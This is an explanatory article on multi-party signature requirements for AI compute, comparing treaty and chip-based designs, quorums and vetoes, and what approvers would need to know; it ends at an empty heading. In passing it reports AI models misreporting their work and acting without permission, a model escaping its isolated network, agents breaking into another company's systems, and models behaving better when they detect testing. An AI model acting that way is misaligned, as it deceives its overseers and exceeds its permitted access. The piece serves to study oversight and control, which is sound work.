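# Multi-party approval of AI compute and the non-military veto

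## What is a multi-party signature requirement for AI compute?

A multi-party signature requirement for AI compute is a rule that allows a large AI computation to run only after several separate bodies have each signed an authorisation for it. Compute means processing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. Some proposals apply the rule to building AI models, and some also apply it to everyday use of the models. In the stricter versions, the chips themselves check the signatures and do not run without them. As far as public records show, no government or company operates such a scheme today.

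In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to train a new model on 20,000 chips over three months and sends the plan to five bodies: the AI regulators of two rival states, an international inspectorate, a panel of independent auditors and a civilian scientific agency. The run needs four of the five signatures, and one of them must be the scientific agency's. Each body reads the plan, may ask for more tests, and signs or declines. The two regulators and the auditors sign first, but the chips stay idle because three signatures are too few. The inspectorate then signs, but the chips remain idle because the scientific agency has not. Once the agency signs, the chips check all the signatures and the run begins. If the agency had declined, the other four bodies could not have started the run.

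### Why the chips

A training run, like the one in the invented case, is the computation that produces an AI model. Operation, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Training uses the most compute of any step in developing a model. One copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but there are a great many copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from two companies. Google put inference at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and the chip designer NVIDIA put it at 80 to 90% of the workload.

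So a signature on training has to cover only one big event, rather than the continuing stream of smaller ones involved in operation. An early signature also matters because once a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are stolen or leaked, people can run copies on machines no regulator knows about. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on operation alone would fail against the most severe risks.

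The signature is attached to hardware because, according to the same paper, four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. The paper uses "AI chips" to mean only the high-end processors in data centres, and argues that laptops and gaming cards should be left alone.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the size in the invented case, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another. Ideas are not excludable in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Finally, compute is *quantifiable*, since inspectors can count chips, measure their speed, and estimate how large a training run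 a site could support.

The *supply chain is also concentrated*. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. These shares date from 2024 or earlier, and the case for governing chips weakens if they fall. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, warns that this concentration is already ending, about as fast as engineers could develop the more ambitious controls.

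Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties and gave data, algorithms and talent no more than "medium" on any. These ratings are judgements, and they concede that their focus on deep learning tilts them towards finding compute important. The rating for detectability seems the least secure. Satellite images can show a building but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres mix AI with other work. Training may also become more dispersed. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using machines scattered across continents. Those models are small next to the largest ones, but training of this kind would leave an inspector with no single building to find.

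Signatures are attractive because they would get around part of this problem. A chip that checks for permission before it works would do so in any building, known or unknown.

### Signatures, quorums and vetoes

A digital signature is a value that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Each body in the invented case is a *signatory*, which holds a secret key and may sign or refuse. The chips need only the public keys, so a thief who takes one apart finds no useful secret, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a design for chips that stop working without fresh authorisation.

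The signature only ties an authorisation to a key, and gives no assurance that the key's owner read or understood the file. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model of how people might jointly govern AI agents, states that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, whatever the charter says, and that questions such as whether a system did harm have to be settled outside the hardware.

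A *quorum* is a rule under which any k of n signatories can approve a run. With a quorum of four out of five, the run can proceed despite one refusal but not two. If all n must sign, the rule is unanimity. A *mandatory signatory* is one whose signature is always required, so it holds a *veto*. Under unanimity, every signatory is mandatory. The scientific agency in the invented case is mandatory and also *non-military*, meaning that its mandate and chain of command lie outside armed forces and defence ministries.

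An authorisation need not be for a single run. An *operating licence* is a signed permission limited by time or use, and when it lapses the chip stops or slows down. Petrie's reason for using licences that lapse, rather than having a regulator order offending chips to stop, is that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Engineers say that a chip *fails closed* if it stops computing when no valid authorisation arrives. A chip *fails open* if it carries on regardless, so withholding a signature does not stop it.

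### Watching, making rules, authorising

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate three powers that a group of states might share: seeing what the others are doing, writing the rules that everyone's chips follow, and permitting or forbidding a particular computation. All three use digital signatures, which makes them easy to confuse, but asking who signs what helps to distinguish them.

When states monitor one another, the chip signs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed measurements of how much computation a training run used, which a regulator could compare with a legal reporting threshold. This way, the five bodies in the invented case would reliably learn how large the developer's run was. They could then complain, impose fines or retaliate, but they would have had no say in whether the run started. Of the three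 arrangements, monitoring is the closest to existing technology. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), developers have already built and released a limited version of certificates that record which model or code produced a given result.

The same paper shows that certificates cover only the chips a state has declared, so they would miss a hidden data centre. Chips that cannot run forbidden work would cover the hidden site as well, provided nobody can tamper with them, but the paper identifies major technical challenges in preventing tampering.

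Joint rule-making controls the use of such chips indirectly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and make it follow a *ruleset* that authorised parties can update. States would jointly decide the rules. A developer whose run fits them could then start it without asking anyone, and a state that dislikes the developer or the run would have no opportunity to object until the next revision. Aarne and Petrie distinguish such agreements from purely verification-based ones, and say that discretionary enforcement powers could supplement either.

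Joint authorisation is discretionary. The signatories approve or reject each act, and they can withhold their signatures from a run that breaks no rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a version with one approver, called "workload approval", in which a verifier clears each job in advance and the chips work only if they receive a valid signature. The invented case replaces that verifier with five bodies and a quorum.

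The act that needs approval can also be much larger than one run. In his essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests industrial AI chips that keep running only if three international bodies all sign once a week, at least one of them not affiliated with any military. The same signatures would cover every such chip in the world, so the signatories could pause all of them or none, and could not single out a developer they distrust. This is still joint authorisation, but it gives the signatories a very different power from the one in the invented case. A proposal for "multilateral control of compute" could mean either, so it is worth checking which.

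### The "start switch"

The cryptographic form of the proposal goes back at least to February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described it briefly in a report on compute. They proposed distributing control over a metaphorical "start switch" for risky training runs, either among several parties or to a governing third party. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" would decide how large amounts of compute are used, including for large inference jobs. Chips would begin processing only after all the parties had signed the workload. The report suggested that government regulators, independent auditors and an international body could hold the keys.

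The paper calls the idea speculative and says that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. It presents chip-based enforcement in general as a direction for investigation, with its feasibility unproven, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable at all. Its precedent is permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, which it cites as an example of *dual control*, where no single person or party can carry out an act alone.

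Two years later, Ansari found three versions of the idea. Sastry and colleagues want every required party to sign. Belfield, a lead author of the 2024 paper, separately proposed that all parties approve large runs before they begin. A design by Petrie and others would let either all or a majority of a chosen set of governments approve operating licences. Ansari put the mechanism in the lowest of four feasibility classes and wrote in April 2026, "No prototype exists." Ansari also listed basic questions that remain open: who chooses the signatories, how they would manage their keys, and what the chips should do if a signatory fails to respond.

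As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a working prototype since then. *Resourced Authority*, from August, allows for a signing key that a threshold of stakeholder representatives would share, but it too is only a model on paper. Digital signatures are routine, and several parties can already share control of a key. The missing part is an AI chip that requires the signatures and resists its owner's attempts to bypass them.

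### What the requirement guards against, and what it creates

One fear behind the proposal is that a single developer or state could start a training run that goes badly wrong and harms people who had no part in the decision and no share in the profit. At present, anyone who owns enough chips can start one. Sastry and colleagues present multi-party control as a way to make it harder for a single actor to cause harm on that scale.

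The other fear is that if governments respond to the lone developer with an off-switch and give one authority the key, that authority will have control over everyone's computing. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling to be political, because it would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept. Even if the authority is not malicious, a thief who copied its key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys.

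Requiring several signatures addresses the first fear fairly directly but the second only in part. If approval must be unanimous, no signatory can license its own projects while the others object, which removes one way of abusing the switch. But any signatory can still halt everyone by not signing, so five parties hold that power instead of one. An ordinary quorum reduces this problem, though a signatory whose approval is mandatory can still block everyone alone. Ansari mentions the reverse arrangement, in which several jurisdictions must agree before anyone's chips are turned off, and says nobody has yet designed it in detail. It would protect users from a lone veto but do very little about a lone developer whose run had already started.

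The power to block is therefore part of the design, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed it. They wrote that the mechanism can be seen as diffusing power, but also as concentrating enormous power in every party that can veto a technical advance. They cited cases outside AI in which well-intentioned vetoes had held up the goals they were meant to serve. In the invented case, the chips would sit idle whether the scientific agency declined because it had found a real hazard in the training plan or because its government wanted a concession on an unrelated issue.

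## Which international designs call for joint approval?

Several published designs would have states share control over AI compute, but only some require multiple signatures before a training run. In others, states agree on a limit that nobody may cross, sign the rules that chips follow, or vote in a single council. A few only have states report to one another. The invented run on 20,000 chips helps distinguish the designs because its outcome would differ greatly between them.

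### A ban with an approval band below it

The most detailed of these texts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary, which MIRI's *Summary* condensed in May 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. It would hold back the development of superhuman AI, possibly for decades, until someone finds a safe way to do it.

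The draft lets anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP, which would take sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips about a week, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, so that developers can't keep improving today's large models. Scher and colleagues set the main ceiling below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They wanted a margin because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute each year.

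In the hypothetical run, twenty thousand H100s working for three months at a third of their rated speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times the ceiling. The draft prohibits runs this large rather than requiring joint approval for them, though it allows supervised exceptions above the ceiling for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The draft requires separate approval for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state where the run would take place first reports it, submitting the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check, at the facility, that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both countries must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. This rule applies in every member state, so if Brazil joined, a laboratory there could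 not start such a run without the consent of both the United States and China.

Oddly, this strict rule covers runs that worry Scher and colleagues much less than the ones they ban. They note that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. They want to monitor these medium-sized runs partly to find out whether better algorithms are making them more dangerous.

At least at first, people would enforce the approvals, without any checks built into the chips. Member states would move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into declared facilities where inspectors have continuing physical access. A cluster of exactly that size would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the draft doesn't require smaller ones to move. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls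 on the chips themselves. If a state or company cheated, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facility.

Running existing models would need no approval. Scher and colleagues think controls on running models would have to be more invasive, and they want to avoid needing them by stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them.

### The council above the inspectors

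An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections at short notice, and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the day-to-day work. Every positive decision needs consensus, so any member can block a change. Any single member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members but argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to consent to a change, and MIRI acknowledges that the two founders may remain the only members.

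The Council also controls whether the ban loosens. The Technical Body may propose a higher ceiling, and if both states accept it, the two inspectors would oversee runs just below the new ceiling. Frontier training would then need the same approvals that the draft now requires for medium-sized runs.

These rules seem to have an unintended consequence. The Technical Body can order a run to pause if monitoring finds worrying behaviour. But a pause order is a decision of the Technical Body, so on a literal reading either state alone could veto it and keep the run going, just as either can stop a run from starting.

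The same veto weakens the Technical Body, the closest thing in the draft to a civilian check. The body can refuse a run if the developer withholds data, and it can pause one later, but two governments appoint and can recall its head, and either one can overrule its decision. Article IV leaves open whether the inspectors come from a civilian agency, an intelligence service or the armed forces.

Disputes may also go to the Council, which has only two members and decides by consensus. If China accused the United States of a secret run, the Council could confirm the violation only if the United States agreed. MIRI's summary includes no rule requiring the accused member to step aside. A member with credible evidence could still act on its own, since the draft authorises individual states to impose sanctions and other measures.

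*Article III*, a related text with the same aim on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no state a veto. Its council has fifteen seats. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and the treaty's members elect the other ten by region. Each seat has one vote, and a simple majority settles almost every decision, though appointing or recalling the agency's head takes two thirds. Ten members must attend for a vote to count, so six votes could change a compute threshold even if the United States and China both opposed it. Scher and colleagues chose their two-member council because they think no agreement can work without those two states, and neither seems likely to leave such a decision to a majority.

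### Signing the rules instead of the run

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the shared control into the chips. A "flexHEG" is an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a security processor that can enforce a ruleset. The chip's owner might set the ruleset or, at the other extreme, a quorum of states might. In the mildest version, the processor only certifies what the chip has done.

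Aarne and Petrie worked out the version with shared rules in more detail. A small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each new ruleset, and smaller states could band together to act as one approver. Alternatively, k of n votes could be enough to approve a ruleset. Some states might then get more votes than others, and a few very large companies might get a vote. Aarne and Petrie suspect major states would insist on enough votes to block a ruleset. Otherwise, a majority could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses.

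Under shared rules, the invented run could start without anyone's approval if it complied. A veto over the rules can also keep them loose. Suppose five states must all sign any new restriction, and four want one after a serious accident. If the fifth refuses, the looser rules may stay in force. Aarne and Petrie concede that the most risk-tolerant approver would dominate the whole system. If the same five states had to sign each training run instead, the most cautious state would dominate. So "unanimity among major states" can describe either a very permissive scheme or a very restrictive one, depending on whether the states must approve rules or runs.

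A veto over the rules can hold developers back in much the same way as a veto over runs. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after some alarming incident, the chips might start out blocking all large workloads, with the states later signing exceptions for types of work they have come to trust.

In these designs, joint approval of individual training runs is a secondary option. Petrie and colleagues briefly mention that chips could require several states to approve a large run if milder measures failed to calm fears that one country was pulling ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest a much weaker rule for operating licences. A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. A user would be shut down only if all of those states refused, so one friendly government could keep a reckless developer's chips running. The licence scheme in Ansari's survey is stricter because it requires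 approval from all or a majority of the governments.

Neither version reserves a place for a civilian agency. Aarne and Petrie envision states, blocs and possibly companies as voters, and a company with one vote among many could not block anything alone.

### Every party's signature, as proposed in 2024

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes linked institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. National regulators would eventually approve the largest training runs at home, as some already do for risky biological experiments and rocket launches. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards and monitor whether states comply with them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. As of 2026, neither the agency nor the agreement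 exists.

Under this plan, no training run needs the agency's approval. The agency can find that a state falls short, and the exporting countries can then cut off that state's chip supply. Belfield expected this to hurt because a few countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) dominate production and chips go out of date too fast to stockpile for long. A civilian body could block a run only at the national level, where a regulator might refuse approval.

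Belfield later lists joint signatures among several hardware features that the agreement might require. The chips for a large run would begin working only once all parties had approved the workload cryptographically, which he compares to "distributing a veto". He gives the idea one short paragraph and doesn't define "all parties". If the phrase covers every member of the agreement, dozens of states might each be able to stop the run; if it covers only the chip-exporting countries, about five could. His stated reason for the feature is that it discourages smuggling, since a smuggled chip is of little use to a buyer who can't get the approvals. That supports locking the chips, but it doesn't explain why several parties should have to approve their use.

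### Safety institutes that can call for a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) comes closer than the other treaty proposals to letting civilian experts stop a training run. It reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional treaty" that relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Britain's belongs to the science ministry. The institutes would choose a compute threshold and periodically test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make the developer pause. According to the paper, the treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and it would need both the United States and China.

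Under this treaty, the hypothetical run could start without anyone's approval, and the institutes would test the model during the run. It is less clear what would justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that doubt is enough for a pause. But they also write that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the institutes must first establish that risk.

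They could mean that doubt about a model's safety is enough to block it, or that the institutes must first find it dangerous. They also report that present tests can't certify a model as safe, so if doubt is enough, the institutes might never approve a frontier model. If the institutes need a finding, a dangerous model could pass because nobody managed to prove the danger. The literature they review is divided on the same question. Some researchers want developers to supply evidence of safety, while another assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous.

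The recommendations also lack a rule for deciding whether the run continues if the institutes disagree, for example if the Japanese institute wants a pause and the American one does not. The institutes might also see different evidence, because only the one in the developer's own country may be able to perform tests that need deep access and security clearances. The others would then have to accept its results. That would leave the decision to a single institute, which would answer to the government with the most to gain from the model.

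### One shared laboratory

States could also share the decision by moving the largest training runs into a laboratory they control jointly. Scholefield and colleagues found three such proposals. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop all models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, would be allowed to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third proposal sets its threshold by level of risk instead of compute. The conditional treaty does not exempt an international laboratory.

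A threshold determines where training may happen, but not who inside the laboratory approves it. A jointly owned laboratory could decide unanimously, by majority, or by deferring to whichever state pays the most. Outside signatures might add little if the same governments already sat on the laboratory's board.

Belfield proposes a project that the United States would run with its allies and the leading AI companies. He thinks the partners are unlikely to make decisions by vote or consensus. The United States would probably notify and consult them, then decide itself. The allies' influence would come from their ability to leave, taking with them money, researchers and much of the chip supply chain. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner countries belong to tiers that partly reflect how much they pay. Such a project would have international members and funding, but only the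 US government's approval would be required.

### Signatures, votes and registers

Other proposals do not call for approval. The Centre for Future Generations suggested in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* that the G7 countries back an International Compute Governance Consortium. It would keep a register of who owns large computing clusters and who uses them, assess the effects, and write standards. In the invented case, the owner of the 20,000 chips would report the run and the customer's identity, but the consortium could not refuse the run. The Centre hopes the register would make it easier to set up a later organisation that does control access.

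Only a few of the designs require several separate signatures for a particular use of compute. Belfield's hardware feature and the "start switch" of Sastry and colleagues both do. Buterin's weekly signatures also qualify, although they cover every industrial AI chip at once. The draft by Scher and colleagues qualifies for medium-sized runs, though the approval is on paper. A flexHEG ruleset can also require several signatures, but they apply to the rules, not to a particular use of compute.

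The councils need several votes within one body. For many purposes, a two-member council that decides by consensus works the same way as two signatures. But if a secretariat carries out the council's decision with a single key, whoever holds that key could bypass the vote. With separate signatures, an inspector or a chip can check each party's consent directly.

Of these designs, only Buterin's reserves a required signature for a non-military body. In the start switch, a civilian regulator or an auditor would have a veto if it held one of the keys, but the design doesn't guarantee either of them a key.

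| Design | Who decides, and by what rule | What they authorise | Enforcement | Can a civilian body block? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start switch (Sastry and colleagues) | Every party with a key | Risky training runs, large inference jobs | Chips | Yes, if it holds a key | Several signatures |
| Weekly signatures (Buterin) | Three international bodies, all of them | One more week of all industrial AI chips | Chips | Yes, at least one signatory is non-military | Several signatures |
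| Multiparty control (Belfield) | "All parties", undefined | Large training runs | Chips | Unclear | Several signatures |
| Draft agreement, runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | US and Chinese inspectors, both | One training run | Inspectors on site, then sanctions or force | Technical Body can refuse or pause, but either state can overrule it | Several signatures, on paper |
| Draft agreement, Executive Council (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China, by consensus | Ceilings, policy, inspections | As above | No | Several votes in one body |
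| Fifteen-seat council (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Mostly simple majority | Thresholds, inspections | International inspections | No reserved seat | Several votes in one body |
| FlexHEG ruleset (Aarne and Petrie) | All approvers, or k of n | The rules that chips follow | Chips | No reserved place | Several signatures, on rules |
| FlexHEG operating licence (Aarne and Petrie) | Any one of several major states | Continued use of a chip | Chips | No | One signature is enough |
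| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes, with no rule for disagreement | Continuing a run above the threshold | States make the developer pause | Yes, through the institutes | Power to pause, no signature |
| Allied project (Belfield) | US government, after consulting allies | The project's own runs | Control of the shared cluster | No | One government decides |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Agency monitors compliance | No individual run | Exporters withhold chips | Only national regulators, at home | Monitoring, backed by export controls |
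| Compute register (Centre for Future Generations) | Nobody approves | Nothing | Duty to report | No | Monitoring only |

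## What would the signatories approve, and what would they need to know?

Signatories could approve a time-limited licence for a chip, a single training run, a change to a ruleset, or the operation of a finished model. The choice affects how much work they have and which risks they cannot control. It also affects how much they can know, because testers can examine a finished model but not a planned one.

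### Four things to sign

Licences need the most signatures but give the signatories the least information. Under Buterin's plan, the three bodies would sign 52 times a year, and the hypothetical three-month run would span about 13 approvals. Each time, the signatories would know which chips the licence covers but not what the chips are computing, so a dangerous run could go ahead under a valid licence. If the signatories learned of the run some other way, they could withhold the next signature, but that would stop everyone else's chips too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences for particular chips, which governments might reserve for serious risks or for owners they trust less.

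Approving runs one at a time ties each signature to a particular developer and plan. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so the number of applications to review might stay small. But it has become hard to say what counts as one run. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. One base model can go through RL many times. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Signatories who had approved only the base run would have no say over the models that followed. They would also have no say over small runs or over what people later did with the finished model.

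The signatories would need to sign a ruleset only when it changes, perhaps once a year or after an accident. But a training run that follows the rules can still produce a dangerous model. The rules can only cover what a chip can measure, such as the number of operations or how many other chips it is connected to, and a chip can't measure whether a model will lie to its users.

Signatories would have the best evidence about a finished model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that he compared it to the American regulator that certifies aircraft. That would mean roughly one approval per model version, plus a standing power to revoke it. It would not cover stolen copies or anything that happens before release. Approval at release would have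 come too late for an incident on 20 September 2026, when a model still in training at OpenAI got out of its isolated network through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Internal use is another gap. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with Californian and European law, and it applies the framework's risk process to models it has released but only "in some cases" to models its own staff use. Amodei has since widened his proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

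### Signing before the model exists

A signatory who approves a training run in advance has to judge a model that does not exist yet. Developers can use a new model's size, data and compute to forecast how well it will predict text, because the error falls along a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law, as these increase. But the forecast is an average over a great deal of text, so it doesn't show whether the model will be able to break into a computer network or will deceive its users.

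GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the problem. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had access to everything about the model's training and still had to test the trained model to find these faults. An outside body reading the plan beforehand would be unlikely to have done better.

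One response is to approve the run in stages. The signatories allow training up to a checkpoint, test the partly trained model, and then decide whether training may continue. Companies already do something similar, though they approve their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. By November a model had to pass a safety review before moving from isolated research to use by employees, and a second one before release to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

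The five bodies in the invented case could sign at the start and again when training reached 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on days 18, 36 and 72 of the 90-day run. For each approval after the first, they would have test results from a model that had already used at least half of the new compute total they were allowing. They would still have to approve the first 18 days without such results, and the model could still develop a dangerous ability between checkpoints.

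Reviews also take time. If all 20,000 chips stood idle for a week at each of the three checkpoints, the developer would lose about 10 million chip-hours, or $20 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A week may be too short. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Sixty days at each checkpoint would extend the three-month run to nine months. The developer could keep training during the review, but then the signatories would be reviewing an outdated version of the model.

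Passing the tests at a checkpoint isn't conclusive either, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set limits beyond which work stops.

### What belongs in the file

To decide on a training run, a signatory would need to know who the developer is, how much compute it plans to use and where the chips are. It would also need test results, an argument that the run is safe, and an account of how the developer protects the model from theft and keeps it from escaping. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, lists what can be verified today or in the near future: the amount of compute and how the operator divides it between training and inference,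 the location of the chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed a safety-testing protocol. The brief adds that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not good enough to verify them reliably to other parties. Outsiders can therefore check the size of a run much more easily than how dangerous the resulting model will be.

| What the signatory needs | What outsiders can check now or soon | What they cannot settle |
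|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Number and speed of chips at declared sites, and later the compute used | Whether the developer will keep to the plan, or has undeclared chips |
| Location | Inspectors can visit and count chips | Whether the developer rents more capacity elsewhere |
| Developer | Cloud companies can check a customer's identity | Who is behind a front company |
| Test results | Evaluators can run tests if the developer gives them access | Whether the tests would reveal the dangerous behaviour |
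| Safety case | Reviewers can read and challenge the argument | Whether it is sound, since much of the evidence comes from the developer |
| Security | Auditors can inspect defences and attack them in trials | Whether they would stop a determined state |

The Board describes a reporting system that could supply the first three items. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but says developers could evade location-based controls by renting capacity in other countries.

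Checking the compute total would require very thorough records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data centre logs what its chips do and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is only 2% of what the invented cluster could perform in three months, so inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chips' working time to rule out a secret run above it.

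The safety case is the part of the file that directly addresses danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

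OpenAI's training safety guidelines include several checks that an outside signatory could use. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that a second team would look for flaws in the safety case for a training run and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. If a new problem undermined the case, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

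The dissenting report may be the most useful of these for a foreign regulator, because its writers would have access that no regulator is likely to get and their job would be to find fault. The internal veto is closer in form to a multi-party signature requirement, but everyone who holds it works for the company that wants the run.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders need access to the evidence behind a safety case to check it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access an employee would have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including partly trained models, source code and monitoring systems, according to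 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Each has a limited assignment. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff they may interview.

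Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A signatory would need that check most, since a safety case depends on the developer doing what it says. However, one term of the pilots would suit an international scheme. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so a signatory would know what the evaluators had been unable to examine.

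Good access may not be enough if the signatories have too much to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Five signatories reviewing a three-month run would probably face the same problem, and might rely on AI systems built by one of the interested parties.

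### Consent and secrecy

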